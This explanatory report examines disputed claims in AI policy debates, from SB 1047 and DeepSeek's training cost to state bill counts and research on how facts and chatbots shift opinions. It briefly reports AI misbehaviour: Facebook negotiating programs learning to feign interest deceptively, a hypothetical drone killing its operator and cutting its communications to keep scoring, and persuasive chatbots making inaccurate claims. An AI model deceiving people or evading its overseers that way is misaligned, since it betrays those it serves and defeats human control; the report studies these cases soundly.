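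Lawyers and investors also confuse computing speed with total computation. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed SB 1047, compared the bill's thresholds with American export controls of the 1990s in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill. Those controls restricted sales of "supercomputers" based on their speed, and a smartphone is now fast enough to be covered. But SB 1047's threshold for models is a total of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An iPhone 14, which performs 15.8 trillion operations a second according to the letter, would need about 200,000 years to reach that total.

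The firm's underlying point, that a fixed compute threshold covers more and more developers as chips improve, is correct. The $100 million test was meant to address this, because as computing gets cheaper, 10<sup>26</sup> operations will eventually cost less than $100 million, and a developer who spends less than that would not be covered. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the legislature added the cost test for this reason to an earlier version that counted only compute.

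### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In December 2024 DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model. Its researchers wrote that training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which is about 57 days if every chip ran throughout. Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, they put the cost at $5.576 million. They wrote that this figure left out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one part of a system to see how much it matters.) It also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

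The figure became famous a month later, when DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that works through problems step by step. CNN compared the $5.6 million with the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars that American companies spend on AI. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value in a day. Other writers wrote that R1, or DeepSeek's whole effort to catch up with American companies, cost $5.6 million.

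The comparison was wrong because it set the cost of a single training run against a total that included research, staff, data centres and failed experiments. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comparable model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei was writing about a competitor and wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China, so he wasn't a neutral source. If his figure is right, DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper than Anthropic's, which is impressive but far from a thousand times cheaper.

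Some people made the opposite mistake and called the $5.6 million a lie. The report stated what the number covered, and the arithmetic is correct. DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000, which again covered only the training.

The 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the table are more relevant to compute thresholds than the price is. Critics of thresholds can reasonably point out that a model competitive with the best American ones fell below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

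### GPT-2, Facebook's chatbots and the drone

People who warn about AI and people who mock the warnings both like to retell certain stories about early models. One is that OpenAI declared a program too dangerous to release, then released it, and nothing happened.

The program was GPT-2, which continued text that a user had started. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about it and a version less than a tenth of the full size. The company withheld the full version "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. It called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. In a headline that day, the Guardian reported the creators as saying the program might be too dangerous to release. OpenAI published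 larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI did withhold the model because it might cause harm, but the headline "too dangerous to release" exaggerated a little by leaving out the company's doubts. The later retelling is worse, because it turns a tentative nine-month delay into a confident prediction of disaster and presents the lack of evidence of misuse by November 2019 as proof that the concern was silly. OpenAI was worried about cheap, convincing machine-written text, and much stronger models have since made such text common.

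The second story is that Facebook shut down two chatbots in 2017 after they invented a secret language. Facebook's researchers had trained programs to bargain over books, hats and balls, using 5,808 written negotiations between people. The programs then practised against each other to get better deals. Nothing in the scoring rewarded proper English, so when both programs learned at once, they drifted into repetitive strings such as "to me to me to me". The researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they kept one program fixed and let only the other learn.

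Facebook published its experiment with negotiating programs in June. At the end of July, newspapers including the Telegraph reported that the company had shut down its robots because they had invented their own language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and said that adjusting an experiment isn't the same as shutting down an AI. Reporters did not make up the part about a language, since Facebook's own blog post had described the programs as developing their own language for negotiating. The false part was the suggestion that engineers had shut the programs down out of fear.

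The coverage also mostly missed another finding in the same paper. Some programs had learned to pretend to want an item they didn't value so that they could later "concede" it, which the researchers described as deception that nobody had designed. This finding matters more than the garbled English to someone deciding whether AI systems need testing before release.

The drone story began at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. According to the society's summary, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for a US Air Force unit, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator refused permission to attack, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to reach it. News outlets around the world repeated the account, some in headlines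 that didn't make clear that nobody had died.

The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. The society then added a statement to its summary in which Hamilton admitted he had misspoken. The scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton said, "nor would we need to" in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

An auditor who compared the news stories with the conference summary would have passed most of them, since they quoted it correctly. To catch the mistake, the auditor would have had to call the Air Force. The correction leaves the policy question open. Researchers have documented many real cases, mostly in games and simple simulations, in which a program found an unwanted way to score points. A campaigner could cite those cases and make nearly the same argument without a factual error.

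### How quickly true claims expire

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned to test AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models. Epoch AI revised the problems between the two scores, so the tests were not exactly the same, but a revision can't explain a difference that large.

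A July 2025 article that said AI failed 19 out of 20 of these problems was accurate, but a legislator who quoted it 14 months later would have been wrong about nearly every problem. Books are especially likely to be out of date, because a year or more often passes between manuscript and publication.

Claims that progress has stopped go out of date even faster. In August 2025, a month after Tier 4 came out, the New Yorker published an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport called *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Its subtitle described OpenAI's new GPT-5 as the latest product to suggest that progress on language models had stalled. Newport was right to report that many users were disappointed by GPT-5. But the claim of a stall was in effect a prediction about future models, and over the following year models improved more on Tier 4 than a reader of the essay would have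 expected.

Supporters of regulation have the same problem. In July 2024 Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had been trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which appears to have been true. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took several times that many. Repeating Wiener's statement now gives the false impression that a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold covers only hypothetical models.

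An outdated claim that AI can't do something usually gives false reassurance, because it makes misuse look harder than it is. An outdated claim about how often AI makes mistakes is more likely to be a false alarm. Including a date in the claim solves most of the problem in both cases.

### Would SB 1047 have jailed start-up founders?

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them and take precautions against disasters such as attacks with mass-casualty weapons. It passed the legislature in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In June 2024 Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, wrote that under the bill developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

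The claim had a basis in the bill's text. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required developers to submit a yearly "certification under penalty of perjury" that they had complied, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. According to the legislature's summary, the bill would expand "the scope of the crime of perjury". At a start-up, the person signing could well be a founder. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, pointed out that perjury in California carries up to four years in prison.

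Andreessen Horowitz made the best case for worrying about the clause. The officer would have had to swear to judgements as well as facts, including the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might reasonably cause. An officer who left out an unlikely disaster might have to defend that choice to a prosecutor. Lawyers would therefore advise companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certifications less useful. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* also pointed out that the bill demanded protections "appropriate" to the risks, and even leading researchers don't agree on what those are.

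However, perjury requires a lie. Brookings quotes the Californian standard, under which the defendant must have stated that something was true while knowing that it was false. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." A developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would therefore not have committed perjury, although an investigation can be unpleasant even for someone who wins in court. Brookings adds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and seldom secure a conviction, but mentions the worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause.

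Few founders would have had to sign anything. At 2024 prices, the bill covered only companies that spent over $100 million on compute to train one model, or used about $42 million of compute to fine-tune a covered model (train it further on new data). Wiener's statement that the bill didn't apply to start-ups was slightly too strong, since some young AI companies had raised that much. Andreessen Horowitz was much less accurate in writing that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, because the bill defined developers as only those who did the initial training or a very large amount of fine-tuning.

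Y Combinator's claim was therefore false. It would have been accurate to say that an executive of a very well-funded AI company could be prosecuted for knowingly lying to the state about safety, but only until 15 August 2024, when Wiener amended the bill to remove the penalty of perjury. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin states that the amended bill "imposes no new criminal liability".

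Opponents also overstated how certain a developer had to be. According to Brookings, critics claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe. The bill required "reasonable assurance", and from June its text stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The August amendments replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a long-established legal standard that Brookings thinks is probably weaker.

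Brookings argues that false claims like these helped to bring about the amendments. If so, they changed the bill by alarming investors and companies that legislators listened to, without needing to persuade the public first. It is hard to tell how much the false claims contributed, since opponents also made fair criticisms of the same clauses. The veto is even harder to attribute to them, because Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that it would catch start-ups.

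### What the bill's author got wrong

In his letter, Wiener accused Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz of "inflammatory distortions" and asked for a debate "rooted in fact". He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer failed to do a safety evaluation or reduce catastrophic risk "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

The bill didn't require the attorney general to wait for a catastrophe. According to the committee's analysis from two weeks earlier, the attorney general could act on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the bill, including by asking a court for an order to stop. Some remedies depended on danger to the public, but an "imminent risk or threat" was enough. The attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

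Two later documents confirm that the letter was wrong. Calvin wrote that after the August amendments developers could "now" face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, and that the change was made because of concern about premature enforcement. Brookings describes the change the same way, adding that Anthropic asked for it and that it made the bill significantly less protective. The amended bill still allowed suits before any harm occurred if the risk was imminent.

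Wiener may have been simplifying, or describing the bill that the amendments would later produce. But his sentence was about when the state could sue a company, which is the main question a company would ask. It made the bill sound less intrusive to companies that might oppose it, and less useful to anyone who wanted the state to act before a disaster.

### A thousand state bills

The claim that American states have proposed over a thousand AI laws became a standard argument for federal legislation that would override them. It is true of 2025 if "proposed" means introduced as a bill and "AI" is taken broadly. Sidley's *Unpacking the December 11, 2025 Executive Order* notes that the White House and the National Conference of State Legislatures both put the number above 1,000.

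MultiState, a company that tracks bills for clients, counted 1,208 "AI-related" bills in 2025 in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* tracker, of which 145 became law. It defines the term "broadly", so the count includes bills that set up committees to study AI, pay for AI education, attract AI investment or regulate driverless cars and facial recognition. It also includes "right to compute" bills, which generally aim to limit regulation of AI.

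*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counts 210 bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI, about 9% of which had been enacted. It leaves out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections and public education. By October, governors had signed eleven bills that regulated companies directly, and nine more were waiting for a decision.

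In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the bills behind the claim. Adler estimated that about 40% were not really about AI, and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers. Applied to MultiState's 1,208 bills, those proportions leave about 70. If these passed at the same 12% rate as the whole list, there would be eight or nine new laws, reasonably close to the eleven that Gluck and colleagues found by a different method. Adler favours state regulation, or at least opposes banning it, but Dean Ball, an official on the other side, had come to a similar view. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), Ball, then in the White House's science and technology office, had said that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation.

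People who use the number rarely describe it this carefully. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said that over 1,000 bills had been introduced, "creating a patchwork of rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements". That is a factual error, because a bill creates no rules until it passes. Hendrix's *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (2025) reports that at the signing, Sacks spoke of over 1,000 bills "to regulate AI", of which over 100 had passed. The second number matches MultiState's count, but the first is an exaggeration, since many of the bills did not regulate anything. A draft of the order contained the claim, but the signed version left it out.

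Opponents of state laws have a better argument that doesn't depend on the figure of a thousand. AI companies sell the same model everywhere, so one strict state can in effect set a national rule, and two states with conflicting requirements can cause problems even if the other 48 do nothing. The 210 bills that Gluck and colleagues counted in 42 states are also enough to create a lot of legal work for a small company. But to show that there is a patchwork, critics have to name the laws that conflict, and Adler complains that they seldom do.

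The number of bills is also a poor guide to the number of laws. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* reports a tally of more than 1,500 bills under consideration in 2026. But *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had passed one fell from 39 to 29. A campaigner who used the bill count to show that regulation was accelerating would have been wrong about the direction.

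The patchwork argument also reached the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz, opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In November 2025 it called the act a clear example of the patchwork state laws that would slow American progress and help China. The claim about slowing progress is a forecast, but "patchwork" was a fair description at the time. According to *The new frontier*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, New York's approach at first differed markedly from California's in its definitions, obligations and penalties. New York then amended the act to match California's law, and the governor signed the changes in March 2026, three months before the primary. By the time people voted, the RAISE Act was better evidence that states were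 copying one another than that they were creating a patchwork.

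## Does learning the facts change which policies people support?

Correct information usually brings people's beliefs closer to the truth, but it changes which policies they support much less often, and the change tends to be small. Policy views are more likely to change when a fact undercuts the reason for an opinion, or when people spend time discussing a subject instead of hearing one sentence about it. Most of the evidence concerns welfare, crime, immigration and vaccines, because researchers were testing the effects of giving people facts about these subjects long before AI policy became a public issue.

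### Welfare, crime and foreign aid

Kuklinski and colleagues surveyed 1,160 Illinois residents by telephone. Interviewers read six facts about welfare to about 300 of them, starting each with "Have you heard that". The facts included the share of American families on welfare (7%), the average yearly payment (about $6,000) and welfare's share of the federal budget (1%). Another group took a multiple-choice quiz on the same facts and rated their confidence in each answer. A control group did neither. Everyone then gave their views on cutting welfare and on limiting payments to two years.

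Between two-thirds and 90% of people got each quiz item wrong, and on most items the errors made welfare look bigger or more generous than it was. Those furthest from the truth were often the most confident. Among people who thought a quarter of families were on welfare, 74% were fairly or very confident in their answer, compared with 47% of those who chose the right answer. Yet people who heard the six facts were no more favourable to welfare than the control group.

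This result is weaker evidence than it seems that facts don't change people's policy views. The interviewers didn't check whether people believed the facts they heard, so some may have rejected them while others accepted them but saw no reason to change their minds. The facts also didn't all favour welfare. Most people underestimated how many mothers had been on welfare for more than eight years, so the true figure would have made welfare look worse and could have offset some of the other facts' effect.

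Kuklinski and colleagues then tried a blunter method on 66 students at Iowa State University. They asked what percentage of the national budget went to welfare, and then what percentage should. The most common guess was 16%, and most students' preferred share was also above the true one. The researchers then told about half of the students the true figure. Among the students who weren't told, the more their guess exceeded their preferred share, the more they wanted welfare cut. A student with a gap of 20 percentage points would score about four points higher on a nine-point scale than a student with a gap of one.

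Among the students who learned the true figure, the gap no longer predicted their views. Overall, they supported welfare spending more, and the difference was largest at the hostile end of the scale. The sample was very small, and Kuklinski and colleagues didn't test whether the effect lasted.

In 2001 the political scientist Martin Gilens reported a similar result from a national survey of American adults. He told some respondents, chosen at random, that the crime rate had been falling, or that foreign aid took up less than 1% of the federal budget. Those told about crime were less likely to want more money for prisons, and those told about aid were less likely to want it cut. The effects were largest among people who already knew the most about politics, presumably because they could see what the fact implied for the policy.

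### The number of immigrants

Americans overestimate the number of immigrants about as badly as they overestimate welfare spending. In one survey they put the foreign-born share of the population at 28%, when it was 12%. People who overestimate the share more tend to be more hostile to immigration, so one might expect correcting the number to soften their views.

Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested this in seven survey experiments over 11 years. They typically asked some respondents whether they had heard a news story about the Census Bureau's estimate that about 12 of every 100 people in the US were immigrants. They presented the correction as a news story to make it less confrontational. Some respondents had to guess the number first, which made their mistakes obvious.

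The information changed beliefs. Sides wrote on the political science site Good Authority that, in one experiment, people's estimates fell by six points after they only saw the figure and by 11 after they received an explicit correction. But the information didn't consistently change attitudes. An earlier version of the paper, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016), reports results from surveys in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The table shows the effect on a five-point scale, where a positive number means that people wanted less legal immigration.

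| Survey | What respondents learned | Change compared with people who only guessed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | National share, after guessing | +0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2008 | National share | −0.29 | 0.14 |
| 2008 | Share in their own ZIP code | +0.05 | 0.13 |
| 2010, Knowledge Networks | National share | +0.23 | 0.11 |
| 2010, YouGov | National share | +0.04 | 0.10 |

Taken individually, three of these five differences are statistically significant, but two point towards restriction and one away from it, so researchers who had run only one survey could have published either conclusion. When Hopkins and colleagues combined the two 2010 surveys, they estimated an effect of +0.10 with a standard error of 0.07 (95% confidence interval about −0.04 to +0.24). For comparison, strong Democrats score 0.58 lower than strong Republicans. So the information may have hardened views a little,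 but it almost certainly didn't soften them by a meaningful amount. The correction also didn't have a larger effect on people whose guesses were furthest off.

Other facts about immigration have had more effect. *Does Information Change Attitudes Towards Immigrants* reports experiments that told people what immigrants are like as well as how many there are. This information improved people's impression of immigrants and made them more willing to donate to a pro-immigrant charity, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But they were no more likely than the control group to sign a petition for easier legal immigration, and no less likely to favour deporting all illegal immigrants. These estimates were precise, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of effect on policy views.

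*Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes* (2024) lists one exception among earlier experiments, a 2020 study by Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth. They showed people research finding that immigration did not harm native workers, and support for immigration rose. *Immigration Is Difficult* suggests that explaining how hard it is to immigrate legally is also more promising than correcting numbers. Few Americans know how the process works, so they are closer to uninformed than misinformed and have fewer false beliefs to correct.

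### Fact-checks and votes

Political fact-checks also tend to correct beliefs without changing much else. Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022) describe several such experiments, including one by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which participants read a news article on Donald Trump's claim, made during the 2016 presidential campaign, that crime was rising. Some versions added FBI statistics showing a long decline. On a five-point scale where 5 meant that crime had gone up a lot, Trump supporters averaged 4.17 without the statistics and 3.31 with them. When the article also quoted Trump's campaign chairman dismissing the statistics, the average was about 3.6, so the denial undid only part of the correction. None of the versions changed how much Trump's supporters or opponents liked him.

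The same researchers ran another experiment straight after that year's first presidential debate. They corrected Trump's claim that jobs were disappearing from Michigan and Ohio, and his supporters' beliefs about unemployment there became more accurate. Five days later those supporters were slightly less likely to think he had won the debate, but just as likely to vote for him.

Voters can reasonably keep supporting a candidate after learning that one claim was false, since they also care about taxes, judges and which party controls Congress. The other corrections that Bailard and colleagues mention are better evidence about policy. Fact-checking Trump's falsehoods about climate change made people's beliefs more accurate without changing their attitudes to related policies. Corrections about COVID-19 vaccines improved factual knowledge without making people more willing to get vaccinated.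 Coppock et al. (2023) conclude from earlier research that fact-checks reliably make beliefs more accurate, but that their effects on attitudes to the politician or group are "minuscule at best".

False claims may also keep affecting people's attitudes after they are corrected, as misinformation did in a 2016 study by Emily Thorson that Bailard and colleagues cite. A resident who reads that a company poisoned a river, and then learns that it didn't, may still like the company less. If so, preventing an error does more good than correcting it, and a correction can fail to change attitudes even if the original error changed them.

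### Does knowing more science make people like it more?

Campaigns to explain science often rest on the deficit model, the idea that people resist a technology because they don't understand it. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues tested this idea in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008) by combining 193 national surveys from 40 countries, conducted from 1989 to 2004. Each survey had a short science quiz, with true-or-false items such as "Ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes, while genetically modified tomatoes do", and questions about attitudes to science or a particular technology.

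After adjusting for age, sex and education, the average link between knowledge and favourable attitudes was 0.08, so someone whose quiz score was one standard deviation higher was 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. If 0.08 were a simple correlation, knowledge would account for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes.

The link differs from this average depending on the subject. General science knowledge had a link of 0.14 with attitudes to science as a whole, about zero with attitudes to genetically modified (GM) food, and slightly below zero with attitudes to environmental science. Knowledge of biology and genetics had a stronger link with attitudes to GM food, about 0.07 by the model's estimates. So knowledge seems to matter more when it is about the thing people are judging. But Allum and colleagues also found a stronger link between biology knowledge and attitudes to environmental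 science. They called this result strange, and it doesn't fit this explanation.

*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, found a positive link between knowledge of science and attitudes to it in all but one of 144 countries. The link is therefore real, but these are all observational surveys, and people who like science may learn more of it. Allum and colleagues adjusted for education but couldn't adjust for everything that makes someone interested in science.

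Knowledge can also polarize people. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, used a national American survey to study six contested subjects. On stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, the gap between conservatives and liberals was wider among people with more scientific education. The results for general education and science literacy were mostly similar. Education made no difference to the gap on GM food and nanotechnology, which are disputed but haven't become part of America's wider political conflicts.

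People who trusted the scientific community more were more likely to accept its findings on all six subjects, and this didn't depend on their education or politics. The climate result is the weakest because only 141 people answered all the relevant questions, although Drummond and Fischhoff note that earlier studies found the same pattern.

They offer two explanations. Educated people may be better at finding arguments for what they already want to believe, a form of motivated reasoning. Or they may be more confident, whether or not they know much about the subject. The second explanation fits earlier studies in which polarisation also grew with how much people thought they knew. If it is right, teaching people more facts about evolution wouldn't by itself widen the gap, because the gap would come from confidence rather than knowledge.

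In 2019, Philip Fernbach and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, France and Germany about GM food, tested their knowledge of science and genetics, and asked how well they thought they understood the subject. The most extreme opponents scored lowest on the test and rated their own understanding highest. The pattern also appeared for gene therapy, but not for climate change denial, perhaps because people take their views on climate from their political party. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a lesson in genetics would make extreme opponents more moderate, though it suggests they are unlikely to look for one.

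### Why some facts work and others don't

The simplest explanation for the mixed results is that a fact changes a preference only if the preference depended on it. Someone who wants foreign aid cut because it is expensive loses that reason on learning that it takes up less than 1% of the budget. But someone who objects to immigration because their neighbours speak another language has no reason to change their mind on learning that the Census Bureau puts immigrants at 12% of the population, not 28%.

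In other cases the attitude comes first, and people choose beliefs to match. Kuklinski and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation of 0.42 between Illinois residents' beliefs about welfare and their policy preferences, but couldn't tell how much of it came from beliefs shaping preferences. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that for immigration, much of the link may come from people who already dislike immigration giving high estimates of the number of immigrants. If so, correcting the estimate removes a justification for the dislike without changing the dislike. In the Niskanen Center interview *The Impact of Policy Misinformation*, a researcher makes the same argument about the false belief that Barack Obama was born abroad, saying that people disliked Obama first and so were more likely to hear the story and believe it.

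Some survey answers don't reflect what people believe. A partisan may say that crime is rising to cheer for a candidate who says so. Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood paid people for correct answers and got more of them, though the people also thought the study less fair. If a respondent already knew the truth, a fact-check changes only what they are willing to tell the interviewer and gives them no new belief that could influence their vote. The Trump supporters in Nyhan's experiment gave more accurate answers about crime after reading the FBI statistics, but they also rated the statistics as less accurate, so some may have been repeating a figure they didn't accept.

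Coppock et al. note that fact-checks' effects on beliefs also weaken over time but remain detectable. Many experiments measure opinions within minutes of the treatment, when effects should be largest, so a small effect in a survey will probably be even smaller by election day.

### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, gives people much more information than a sentence in a survey, and time to think about it. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a weekend, or several online sessions, on the subject. Participants get briefing materials that advocates on different sides have checked for balance. They discuss the subject in small groups with trained moderators and agree on questions, which they put to a panel of competing experts. They then answer the original survey again, and the organisers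 usually compare their answers with those of a control group that didn't take part.

Participants in deliberative polls often change their minds. Fishkin's first, in Britain in 1994, was about crime, and participants came away less convinced that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce it. Gilens found a similar effect from giving people a single fact about crime, but the cause is harder to identify in a deliberative poll. Participants may have responded to a statistic, a good argument, the mood of the group or a weekend away from the news. The people who accept the invitation may also be unusually willing to listen. A deliberative poll is therefore a fair guide to what willing members of the public would think after serious discussion, but it reveals little about what a national advertising campaign with the same facts would achieve.

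Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has held these events on AI, including one for Meta in October 2023 with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed how AI chatbots should behave, and tended to accept chatbots drawing on a user's past conversations or acting like a human, as long as users were told. This shows that ordinary people can give usable, conditional answers to fairly technical questions about AI. It is weaker evidence about support for laws, because Meta commissioned the event to inform its own products and the questions were mostly about chatbot design.

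### Persuasive chatbots and false claims

A conversation with a chatbot also gives people more information than a survey question does, and it costs far less than a weekend of moderated discussion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 British political issues, and in each one the model tried to persuade the participant to accept a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation lasted nine minutes.

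These conversations changed policy opinions far more than the welfare or immigration facts did. The average effect was 9.4 points, or 15.2 among people who had initially disagreed. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model wrote. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. If the effect kept fading at that rate, about a sixth would remain after two months, though fading often slows.

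The results probably differ from those of the immigration experiments because the chatbots made arguments. Hopkins and colleagues gave people one number and left them to work out what it meant, whereas a chatbot picks facts that support its position, explains why they matter and answers objections. It can do this for either side of an issue, so a 9-point shift towards a policy isn't evidence that people now understand it better.

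Hackenburg and colleagues also tested eight ways of instructing the models to persuade. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less effective. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people worry about, added less than half a point on average.

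The researchers then used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted those above 50 as accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
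|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of an older one (August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking, from at least 12 draft replies, the one most likely to persuade (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Further training on the most persuasive earlier conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to use made-up information (largest Llama model) | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

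The most persuasive combinations of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points. In those conversations, the models made an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Users of the most persuasive chatbots therefore received between six and seven inaccurate claims on average, compared with about one across all conditions.

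The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. A model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. More likely, a model told to produce many facts runs out of good ones. The result for further training in the table supports this, because accuracy rose by nearly five points with no loss of persuasion.

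An honest persuader could therefore probably do about as well as a dishonest one, given enough accurate material. But a campaign that tests messages only for persuasiveness has nothing to stop it from choosing less accurate ones. The work of checking 22 claims also falls on the listener, who has nine minutes and may not know the subject.

These were paid survey participants who could have left after two exchanges without losing pay. They stayed for seven on average, so they seem to have found the conversations interesting. Hackenburg and colleagues still doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot in ordinary life. Those who would are probably more interested in politics than most and may already have firmer opinions.

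## Do mistaken beliefs about AI change which safeguards people want?

Mistaken beliefs about AI probably have a small effect on which safeguards people want, but they don't seem to be the main reason people want governments to regulate AI or stop data centres. Many Americans have a false picture of how chatbots work, and some of what they believe about data centres is wrong or unproven. But opponents of data centres usually have several objections, so answering one rarely changes their minds. People who know more about AI are also more likely to support regulating it. Most polls are weak evidence because few pollsters compare people who have read a correction with people who haven't, and some word their questions in ways that favour one answer.

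### How people think chatbots work

In December 2022, Pew Research Center quizzed American adults on six everyday uses of AI, such as spam filters and shopping recommendations, and 30% recognised all of them. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, worked with the firm Tavern Research to ask 2,301 American adults harder questions about how chatbots work. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the full set of answers.

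Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Only 28% knew that a chatbot answers by guessing the next words from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a prewritten script, and 6% thought a person writes each reply.

Random guessing among those four options would be right 25% of the time, so 28% is hardly better than chance. But random guesses would have been spread evenly, and nearly half of the respondents chose the database. Many of them therefore seem to share a false belief, although the pollsters would have had to ask how confident people were to confirm this. Regular users did no better, with 27% right and 44% choosing the database.

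The database answer is also less wrong than it used to be, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. They still generate the reply themselves, and it can be wrong even when the search finds the right page.

Mishra's claim that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up is too strong. The pollsters asked what "hallucinations" means, the technical term for statements that a model invents, and 51% chose the right answer. Someone who had caught a chatbot inventing a court case but had never heard the term could easily have got this wrong.

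Some of these beliefs could affect which safeguards people want. A third of respondents thought that programmers had written rules for how AI should write. If that were true, a regulator could find the rule behind a harmful answer and order the company to delete it. But a model learns from data, so developers have to test it to find out what it will do. Someone who thinks it follows written rules may see less need for tests. Mishra doesn't compare people's answers with their views on regulation, so this connection is only a guess.

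### Which beliefs about data centres are false?

Polling by Public First and ITIF, a technology policy think tank, found that Americans became significantly more likely between January and July 2026 to believe that data centres raise electricity bills, deplete water supplies and harm the planet (Route Fifty, *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* also reports that views have become more negative since January, but that many people are unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them.

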